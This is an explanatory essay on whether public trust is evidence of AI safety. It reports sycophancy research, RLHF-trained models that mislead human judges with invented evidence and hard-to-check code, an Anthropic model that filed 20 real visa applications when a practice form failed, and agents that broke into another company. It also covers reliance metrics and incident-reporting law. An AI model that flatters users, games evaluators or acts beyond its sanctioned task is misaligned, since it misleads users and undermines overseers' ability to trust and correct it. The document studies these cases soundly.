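A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, which isn't the same as trusting the chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured trust directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or challenged them.

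Across the experiments, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its capability 6 to 8% higher and its integrity 6 to 9% higher. They were also about 13% more inclined to use it again. The flattery made them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose chatbot had challenged them.

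The gains in trust are small, and some of the people in the live conversations may have been in the right, in which case the sycophantic chatbot gave them the better advice. The other two experiments avoid this problem by using disputes in which an online community had already agreed that the person was in the wrong, and people still trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. So a developer could probably raise its trust score a little by making its chatbot worse at giving personal advice.

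### Training on human approval

Researchers had warned before the GPT-4o episode that training on approval could make models more convincing without making them more accurate. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot is trained to score well with that second model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote computer programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was right, or ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

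The models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved of their output more often. The last column covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong output that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
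| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people thought to run.

These results look weaker than they did in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that supplied the rewards never saw the passage. The question-answering model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and instead learned to give answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups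 and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that the newer model would mislead people less. The original researchers, in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, defended the design as realistic because people with little time can't check long documents either.

Both sides accept that rewarding approval can create an incentive to mislead. They disagree about how often ordinary training does so, and the critics are right that Wen and colleagues' setup exaggerated the frequency. But the setup fairly closely resembles the pharmacy, whose customers can't look up the drug interaction and so can reward a chatbot only for sounding right. When the judge could check the answer, telling the truth became the better way to earn approval.

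*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80% and also increased four kinds of misleading language. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when this kind of training makes a model agree more with users' mistakes. For light training,

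change in the rate of agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × g

Here β is the strength of the training, p is the share of answers that agreed with the user's mistake before training, and g is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user. With invented values of β = 0.5, p = 20% and g = 0.5, agreement rises from 20% to about 24%. If the reward favoured corrections by the same margin, agreement would fall to about 16%. If the model always corrected its users before training, p would be 0 and light training would not increase agreement.

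Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score answers to questions in which a user had suggested something false. On roughly 30 to 40% of these questions, the reward models gave agreement a higher score than correction. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. So training on approval often improves honesty, and does harm mainly where people prefer to hear that they are right. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

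### Does reputation keep companies honest?

Economists reply that a company can gain customers for a while by faking trustworthiness, but will lose those customers and more if the truth comes out. Suppose a false announcement would win the pharmacy $500,000 of business and exposure would cost it $5 million. Lying is then profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 10%.

The best evidence for this comes from financial fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators pursued for misreporting their finances. For each dollar of inflated market value, a company lost that dollar and about $3.08 more when the truth emerged. The researchers attributed $0.36 of the additional loss to legal penalties and $2.71 to damaged reputation.

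The evidence from product recalls is less consistent. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that shareholders of drug and car companies lost considerably more from recalls than the recalls cost to carry out. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little effect on share prices. A recall also differs from a lie, and punishing companies heavily for recalls might discourage them from admitting faults.

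Reputation seems to protect customers better than bystanders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost about as much market value as their legal penalties would explain, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. A likely reason is that the people who breathe the pollution often don't buy the product. The women whose photographs Grok altered and the pedestrian whom Cruise's taxi dragged were also bystanders.

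Deterrence also requires someone to discover the deception. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, even though auditors, investors and regulators look for them. A one-in-three chance of discovery would still deter the pharmacy in the example above. But the chance may be much lower for a rare fault in a chatbot whose conversations nobody outside the company can see.

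The AI cases give mixed support to the argument from reputation. California suspended Cruise's permits within about three weeks of the incomplete briefing, which supports the argument, although the suspension required a regulator with the power to stop the cars. X announced its restrictions on Grok's images in January 2026, but Virginia didn't sue over those statements until November.

Punishing lies doesn't help when a company raises trust without lying. It may release only true facts, sincerely believe in a fix that doesn't work, or train its chatbot on what users like. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it and developers benefit when users return. GPT-4o is a partial counterexample, because its flattery was so crude that its developer had to reverse the change within days. But the sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues'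 live conversations took the user's side about as often as leading commercial systems do, and participants frequently described such chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

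## What is the best case for counting trust, and whose trust?

The best case for counting trust begins with falls in trust, which can be a warning. A developer that manipulates trust nearly always wants to raise it, which makes a recovery hard to interpret but doesn't discredit a fall in the same way. If trust drops while the company is apologising and advertising, something has outweighed the campaign. Two other arguments don't depend on trust predicting anything: trust affects how many people get hurt, and people exposed to a risk deserve a hearing about it.

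### Trust as an early warning

Users sometimes notice a problem before a company's tests detect it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case in its programming tool in spring 2026. On 4 March Anthropic cut how much the model reasoned by default. On 26 March a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April a new instruction to keep answers short made its code worse. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its own staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. It had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

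The users were right about faults that the tests had missed. However, programmers use a coding tool all day and soon find out if their code fails, which isn't true of people who ask a chatbot about medicines. The faults also concerned quality, not safety. And the complaints were more useful than a trust score would have been, because engineers couldn't have learned from a drop in trust from 60% to 50% that they should look at idle sessions. Anthropic thanked people who had sent feedback through the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples.

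Trust can reveal problems that complaints miss when people sense something is wrong but can't describe it. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were concerned about the model's tone and style. Their vague unease pointed towards a real fault. But we know about this unease because it turned out to be justified, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine.

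False alarms matter because serious new faults are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one appears in 2% of months. Trust drops without an obvious cause in 60% of those months and in 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 6, which is respectable, but the probability of a fault after a drop is only

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 11%

If a fault would do $1 million of damage, a fall in trust is enough reason to spend $20,000 on a check that would catch it, but not enough on its own to close the service at a cost of $500,000. So a fall in trust can be evidence about safety, but mainly as a reason to look for better evidence.

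### When distrust keeps people from a safer system

People who trust an AI system too little may ignore it when it is right, which *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) calls disuse. Disuse is dangerous when the alternative is less safe. If Waymo's published injury crash rates applied to the trips that nervous passengers avoid, there would be about three more injury crashes for every million miles those passengers travelled with a human driver instead.

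This is a good reason to correct undertrust, but it treats trust as a cause of safety. It doesn't make trust evidence of safety, because an assessor can't recognise undertrust without already knowing the crash rates. More trust can also cause harm, for example if it leads more drivers using Tesla's Autopilot to look at their phones.

Raising people's trust in automation may not even get them to use it when it would help. Peters and Visser cite a finding by Lee and Moray that operators left automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Someone who overrates their own driving might therefore avoid a driverless taxi even if they don't underrate the taxi.

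### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Trust affects safety more dependably when people trust whoever receives their reports of problems. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

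The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Few people in aviation wanted to use it, since the FAA could punish them for what they admitted. Contributors to an earlier FAA study of near-collisions also believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data, according to Eisenbraun (1980) in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*. In 1976 the FAA asked the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run the system instead. The main aviation organisations agreed to support it after winning some changes to the database. The system soon received more than 5,000 reports a year, although its designers had expected 2,000.

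Analysts read each report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip with the reporter's name, remove other identifying details and destroy the original. The anonymised report can go into a public database, and warnings about urgent hazards go to whoever can fix them. The FAA promises not to fine reporters or suspend their licences for a violation, on conditions listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The main ones are that the violation was accidental and involved no crime or accident, that the FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years, and that they reported within 10 days.

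The programme's director said it had never broken confidentiality in a million reports, according to the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2012). By April 2026 the programme had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is roughly one alert for every 280 reports.

Some pilots presumably report to protect themselves. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the immunity. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA had completed 324. He also said that at least one airline had given pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems reported. Aviation groups replied that abuse was rare and that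 people would stop reporting without protection.

The two sides compromised. Immunity would cover only the person who filed the report, not everyone involved, and the FAA could still record a violation. People kept reporting, and NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. More flying and online forms probably account for some of the growth in reports, but the continued reporting suggests that reporters need some protection and a recipient they trust, not the full immunity that aviation groups defended in 1979.

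NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents these reports prevented, but some of the corrections are easy to identify. One alert led an airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery when wet.

The trust here is in NASA and in the FAA's promise, not in aircraft. A pilot may trust NASA enough to report an unreliable cockpit display. More trust of this kind can also make flying look more dangerous, because pilots report a larger share of their near misses. Suppose they have 1,000 near misses in one year and report 10% of them, then have 800 the next year and report 20%. Near misses have fallen by a fifth, but reports have risen from 100 to 160. Reports can also fall for reasons unrelated to trust, as they did by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights.

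NASA warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample. It once planned a permanent survey to track how often safety events happened, but the project ended in 2007, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Asking pilots how many near misses they have had is much closer to measuring safety than asking how much they trust the system.

AI developers don't yet have an equivalent of NASA, which takes reports of mistakes from pilots. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects, has proposed an exchange where companies could report such failures. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United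 Nations official who once reported his own mistake to NASA, objects that the participating organisations would run the exchange and governments would only observe. He would keep individual reports confidential but make the lessons public. A reader replied that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft even if the pilot reports nothing, while outsiders often can't see what an AI system did inside a company.

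*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and discusses mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary channels. A mandatory rule reduces the need for trust where a regulator can detect unreported incidents. Otherwise, the regulator depends on people choosing to report them. Even a perfect reporting channel for developers would miss some failures, because anyone can download certain models and run them privately. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting partly for that reason.

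### The claim of people at risk

Bystanders, such as pedestrians near driverless taxis or women whose photographs Grok altered, may gain nothing from the system that puts them at risk. It seems unfair for a company to impose risks for its own benefit without hearing from the people who bear them, even if their opinions don't help predict the failure rate. They may also know things that the failure rate doesn't measure, such as which harms they could recover from and whether they had any real choice.

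In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) describe a case where a technical assessment misses reasons for distrust. A health insurer uses a scoring system to predict customers' future illnesses and raises the premiums of those with high scores. Independent agencies have certified the system, but Paaßen and colleagues argue that a customer could still be justified in distrusting it. The insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate risk, even if it doesn't do so; the customer can't see how the score works; and perhaps no machine should make such a decision, however accurate its score.

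A claim to be heard requires a developer or regulator to find out what people object to, answer them and sometimes change the plan. It doesn't give the objectors a veto, which could let mistaken fears harm other people. If a nervous majority could block driverless taxis, for example, blind people might lose a safe way to travel alone.

A trust score is a poor way to consult people. A rating of 2 out of 5 doesn't show whether someone fears a crash, dislikes being filmed or wants to protect a taxi driver's job. A national poll gives someone who lives on the taxi's route the same weight as someone who will never see the taxi. A company could meet a trust target by advertising until people stopped objecting, without answering their objections. The argument therefore supports consulting people as a value in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust may also be valuable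 for its own sake, in which case losing it is a harm even if nobody gets hurt. Neither point makes trust evidence of how likely another crash is.

### Well-placed trust and healthy distrust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that people who try to rebuild trust usually have the wrong aim. "Nobody sensible simply wants more trust," O'Neill (2013) writes in *How to trust intelligently*. Sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and withhold trust from those who don't. For O'Neill, people deserve trust if they are reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'*, she mentions the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings.

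This changes what an assessor should want. In an invented example, three medical chatbots pass an independent test and three fail. At first, 40% of customers trust each of the six.

| | Trust in chatbots that passed | Trust in chatbots that failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After an advertising campaign for all six | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After publication of the test results instead | 60% | 20% | 40% |

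The campaign raises average trust by 20 points but doesn't help customers choose better. Publishing the results doesn't change the average, but it creates a 40-point gap in trust in favor of the better option. An assessor who looked only at the average would prefer the campaign.

O'Neill also explains why a company shouldn't pursue trust directly. In her Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor*, she says that the other party gives or withholds trust, so a company can only offer evidence that it deserves it. An audit helps if it shows whether someone is trustworthy, but O'Neill observes that much recent auditing has produced mistrust. In the Times Higher Education interview *Onora O’Neill*, she adds that metrics "sound wonderful but create perverse incentives".

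The weak point in O'Neill's advice is that ordinary people often can't tell who deserves trust. The customers in the example needed someone else to run the test. Her aim is sound, but it requires measuring safety before assessing whether trust is well placed, so trust can't substitute for measuring it.

If trust should sometimes be low, distrust can be useful. Paaßen and colleagues call distrust healthy when it is a justified, careful response to how someone uses an AI system. A person can both trust and distrust the same system, as when a customer trusts the pharmacy's chatbot about opening hours but nothing else. Peters and Visser argue that to prevent overtrust, people need to recognise reasons not to rely on a system in a particular case, and that making them less willing to rely on it is not enough. This is a proposal based on earlier research, not an experimental result, but it fits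 the pharmacy well, because a general loss of confidence might stop customers from using good advice as well as bad.

Not all distrust is healthy, and one way to tell is to ask what would change the person's mind. If a customer says "a test by independent pharmacists", the company knows what to provide. If nothing would change the customer's mind, the distrust provides little information about this chatbot, although the customer may have a moral objection that deserves an answer.

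### Competence, honesty and whose trust to count

Trust in a system's competence and trust in its developer's honesty can move in opposite directions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The episode is a reason to trust the model less and, if anything, to trust the company's reports more. A single score combining both kinds of trust could stay the same even though each had changed.

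The two kinds of trust also call for different responses. If experts lose trust in a system's competence, the assessor should test the system. If they lose trust in the developer's honesty, as regulators did with Cruise, the assessor should rely less on the developer's own data. It would be a mistake to penalise a developer because trust fell after it voluntarily reported a failure, since other developers would then have a reason to keep quiet about theirs. The FAA faced the same problem with pilots, and in October 2026 it tried to encourage voluntary reporting by protecting some of the safety information that industry groups share (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

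Outsiders often mix trust in an AI system with trust in the companies or governments that use it. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of research, finds that distrust of these institutions carries over to the system. The people in the table differ in how well they could separate the two kinds of trust, and in why they might want to trust the system.

| Whose trust | What they can observe | What they can judge | What they gain by trusting |
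|---|---|---|---|
| General public | News, announcements, occasional encounters | Whether a risk seems acceptable; rarely how large it is | Often little, especially for bystanders |
| Users | Their own results | Frequent, obvious failures | Convenience and less checking |
| Trained operators, such as pilots or pharmacists | Many cases, including near misses | Whether an output is wrong in their field | Less work, but they may share the blame for an accident |
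| Employees | Internal tests, logs and skipped steps | Whether public statements match what happened | Pay, shares and good relations with managers |
| Regulators | Required reports and records they can demand | Compliance, and competence if they have technical staff | Fewer disputes, but criticism if they are wrong |
| Insurers | Claims and the cost of settling them | Whether losses match the price of cover | Premiums, but they lose money if they are wrong |
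| Independent evaluators | Their own test results, within the access they get | Performance on the failures they test for | Repeat business if the developer pays them |

Trained operators and employees probably give the best early warnings. A pharmacist who sees hundreds of answers can recognise a dangerous one, and an engineer may know that nobody tested an update. But an employee who owns shares has a reason to stay optimistic, so that employee's doubt is more informative than their confidence. The same applies to an evaluator who hopes the developer will hire them again.

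Insurers risk their own money on their judgement. If an insurer doubled the pharmacy's premium after the announced fix, the assessor would have good reason to ask why. A low premium is less reassuring, because the insurer may have capped what it would pay or excluded the harms that worry the public. The insurer also learns little about harm to people who never make a claim.

Evaluators can best judge whether a particular fault is gone, if they choose their own questions. The public is usually in the worst position to judge that, but it includes most of the people who have a claim to be heard. An assessor could reasonably ask the pharmacists whether the chatbot's answers are safe, and ask customers whether they want a chatbot to answer such questions at all.

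## What should be measured after an incident?

An assessor who asks pharmacists whether the chatbot's answers are safe still has to compare their trust with the chatbot's performance. Researchers have devised several measures for this, and they show how well people cope with the mistakes a system still makes. But to find out whether an update removed a fault, the assessor needs evidence about the update itself.

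### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

A customer who follows the chatbot's advice 90% of the time may be sensible or reckless, depending on which answers they reject. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and can then change their own. The method counts only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, since agreement doesn't show reliance.

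relative AI reliance = times the person switched to correct advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.59% to 38.87%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.87% without highlighting and 69.45% with it). Average trust also hardly changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected any change in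 behaviour.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies similar measures to language models and adds a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of correct advice that people follow ÷ share of wrong advice that people follow

This is a likelihood ratio for the observation that someone followed the advice. Schemmer and colleagues' averages give a ratio of about 1.05 (29.59/28.13) without the highlighting and 1.27 with it. A participant's decision to follow the AI was therefore almost no evidence that the AI was right.

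Both parts of the ratio matter, because people can do better on average without getting better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they also made people more willing to follow the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 40.0% without explanations to 37.7% with them. If an AI system is usually right, people can improve their results just by following it more often, but this doesn't protect them from its rare dangerous answers.

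Researchers have mostly tried such measures on novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It is therefore unclear how the measures would work with pharmacists.

### Measuring what mistakes cost

Schemmer and colleagues' measures count every mistaken choice equally. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure what the mistakes cost. They start with the reliance level, which is how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then compare four average scores, such as the number of correct final answers:

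- R₀ is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever does better overall.
- R is the best score anyone could get by choosing between the two case by case with the available information.
- Rₘ is the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real participants did, but chooses the right cases.
- B is the score the participants actually got.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that a person can gain by combining their own judgement with the AI's. Guo and colleagues divide two kinds of loss by it:

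reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

The two losses call for different remedies. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal et al. in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal et al. had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too often, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions did far more harm. If the pharmacy's customers have the same problem, they need to know which questions the chatbot gets wrong, and a general warning to trust it less won't help them much.

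### Two chatbots with equal trust

In an invented example, two pharmacies' chatbots, A and B, each give a dangerous answer. Each company announces an update, and trust in each chatbot returns to 60%, but only A's update works. Researchers then give customers 1,000 difficult yes-or-no questions about whether two medicines are safe together. Before the updates, each chatbot got 200 of these questions wrong. Now A gets 20 wrong and B still gets 200 wrong. On their own, customers get half the questions right, both among those the chatbot gets right and among those it gets wrong. When they disagree with the chatbot, they follow it 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

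| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 60% | 60% |
| Reliance level | 90% | 90% |
| Relative AI reliance | 90% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 10% | 10% |
| Ideal reliance level | 98% | 80% |
| Customers' wrong final answers | 68 | 230 |
| Chatbot's wrong answers | 20 | 200 |

The first four measures can't distinguish the chatbots. Relative AI reliance covers only correct advice, and relative self-reliance covers only wrong advice, so neither depends on how often the advice is wrong. A company could publish excellent figures for both even if its chatbot were no safer than before.

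The ideal reliance level, from Guo and colleagues' framework, does differ between the two chatbots. Customers disagree with each chatbot on 500 questions. A is right on 490 of them, so someone who could always tell which answer was right would follow A 98% of the time. B is right on 400, so they would follow B 80% of the time. Customers who follow both chatbots 90% of the time rely on A too little and on B too much. But calculating the ideal level requires first counting the chatbots' mistakes, and that count already shows which update worked.

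Guo and colleagues' formulas can also mislead someone who uses them to compare systems. The loss is 40 correct answers for A and 50 for B, but the formula for reliance loss divides each by the maximum number of correct answers that perfect customers could add to the chatbot's own score. That maximum is 10 for A and 100 for B, so reliance loss is 4.0 for A and 0.5 for B, which makes A look worse although it is safer. An assessor comparing two systems should use the losses before dividing.

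Customers would be unlikely to work out the difference between A and B for themselves. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in Britain 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Some people saw a more accurate set of predictions than others. Participants' judgements didn't match the system's performance any more closely as they saw more cases. The researchers never told them which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from, but the pharmacy's customers are usually in the same position.

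Ventura and colleagues also found that people barely distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate. So an assessor might lose little information by asking customers how many of the chatbot's answers they think are dangerous, instead of how much they trust it. The assessor could then compare an estimate such as 1 in 10,000 directly with a test result, which isn't possible with a trust score of 5 out of 7.

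### When there is no known right answer

All these measures assume that someone knows which advice was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this assumption often fails. They describe a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. Measures of calibrated trust would count this as a success, although the hiker might have done better to wait or turn back.

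Benk and Sokol say that calibration needs a known correct answer, a stable standard to judge the system by, and a decision whose aims and options are already settled. They borrow the term "small world" for problems like this, where people can list the possible outcomes. In a "large world", people may not know what could happen or even what they want, and an AI system can change what they want while they use it. In their view, Guo and colleagues' framework works only once the decision problem is settled. They argue that researchers use calibration where its assumptions don't hold, not that trust is irrelevant.

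The objection barely weakens a test for a known fault. Pharmacists can agree that two medicines are dangerous together, and the danger doesn't change when a customer talks to the chatbot. An assessor also needs only to recognise dangerous answers, not to know the best answer to every question. The hiker's tool would fail a safety test that counted injuries instead of wrong distances.

The objection is stronger where people disagree about what counts as harm. Clinicians may disagree about how a chatbot should answer someone who is grieving. A chatbot that gradually makes a lonely person more dependent on it may also change how that person judges its advice. And a test built around one known fault cannot show whether the pharmacy should offer medical advice through a chatbot at all. In such cases, an assessor should report what experts disagree about instead of reducing the answers to a single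 error rate.

### Evidence that a fix worked

The most direct evidence of a fix starts with identifying what caused the failure. Suppose the pharmacy's engineers suspect that the chatbot reads an outdated list of drug interactions. They can replace the list, then put the old one back. If the dangerous answers stop and then return, the engineers have good evidence that they found the cause. A company can game this by naming a true but superficial cause. For example, an employee may have loaded the wrong list, but the assessor also needs to know why nobody checked it.

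The next step is a test that reproduces the failure. The old version must fail it, since otherwise a pass by the new version shows no improvement, so the company has to keep a copy of the old version. Testers also have to repeat the test, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If the old version gave the dangerous answer 30% of the time, a single safe answer from the new one is weak evidence of improvement, because the old version would have given one 70% of the time. Ten safe answers in a row are better evidence, since the old version would produce them less than 3% of the time (0.7^10). The easiest way to game the test is to correct only the answers to the published questions, so testers should keep some questions secret, with different wording and different pairs of medicines.

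Tests can miss conditions that occur in ordinary use, so the assessor also needs the recurrence rate:

recurrence rate = repeat failures after the fix ÷ exposure after the fix

If the fix did nothing, the chance of seeing no repeat failures is roughly

e^(−old failure rate × exposure)

Suppose an AI system gave 1 dangerous answer per 1,000 drug-interaction questions before an update meant to fix the problem. Even if the update did nothing, there is a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous answers in the next 1,000 questions, and a 5% chance of seeing none in the next 3,000. So 3,000 answers with no dangerous ones would be fairly good evidence that the update helped, but not that the rate is now as low as 1 in 10,000. Somebody also has to check the answers, since customers may miss the dangerous ones.

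A company can lower its reported recurrence rate by counting questions unrelated to the original failure. If only 1% of customers' questions are about drug interactions, a rate of 1 dangerous answer per 1,000 of those questions becomes 1 in 100,000 when the company counts every question, including those about opening hours. The company can also lower the rate by defining a dangerous answer narrowly. The assessor should therefore define a dangerous answer and decide which questions to include before the count begins.

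A fix can also cause new failures, for example by making the chatbot refuse harmless questions. Testers should therefore include questions the chatbot ought to answer, as well as questions about medicines unrelated to the original failure. A company can game these checks by testing only subjects the update couldn't have affected.

Complete disclosure means the assessor learns about every known case of the failure, the tests the new version failed as well as those it passed, and any other changes the company made at the same time. If the assessor doesn't know about those other changes, they might credit the update with an improvement the changes caused. A company can technically disclose a fact and still hide it, for example by putting it on page 900 of a report, or by showing it in a video without pointing it out, as Cruise's staff say they did. The assessor could ask a senior manager to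 sign a one-page list of the worst facts the company knows.

Independent verification makes the other evidence harder to fake. The testers should choose their own questions, and the company should not be able to stop them from publishing the results. A company can still skew the results by hiring lenient testers or by giving them a better version of the system than customers get. Some testing should therefore go through ordinary accounts, as it did when Reuters' reporters tested Grok's restrictions on themselves.

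An assessor who can take only one of these measurements should probably choose a secret test that outsiders run on both the old and new versions. The results are available within days, whereas measuring the recurrence rate may take months. Assessors who can do more should also track recurrence, because Waymo's freeway failures returned more than three months after the company installed new software.

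### What the rules require

Few regulators collect this evidence. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which are AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The sources for the first two laws are AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template and adds independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law's main starting date comes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and its reporting deadline comes from Carahsoft, a software distributor. The table also includes the European Union's AI Act and the US federal order on crashes.

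| Rule | What companies must report | Main deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death | Originally 2 August 2026; delay proposed |
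| US federal crash order | Certain crashes involving automated driving | 5 days for the most serious | 2021, amended 2025 |

The state laws wouldn't cover most of the failures that change public trust. In California and New York, a critical safety incident has to involve one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury
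- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

A wrong answer that puts one pharmacy customer in hospital would probably not qualify.

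Even when an incident qualifies for reporting, the state learns little about the fix. California and New York specify the same four items for a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither state requires the report to include a cause, a remedy or a recurrence rate. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

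SB 53 begins with a finding that public trust would benefit from more information about AI. But both SB 53 and New York's law exempt individual incident reports from public-records requests. The public gets only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Someone reading a summary couldn't tell whether a particular company's failure had happened again.

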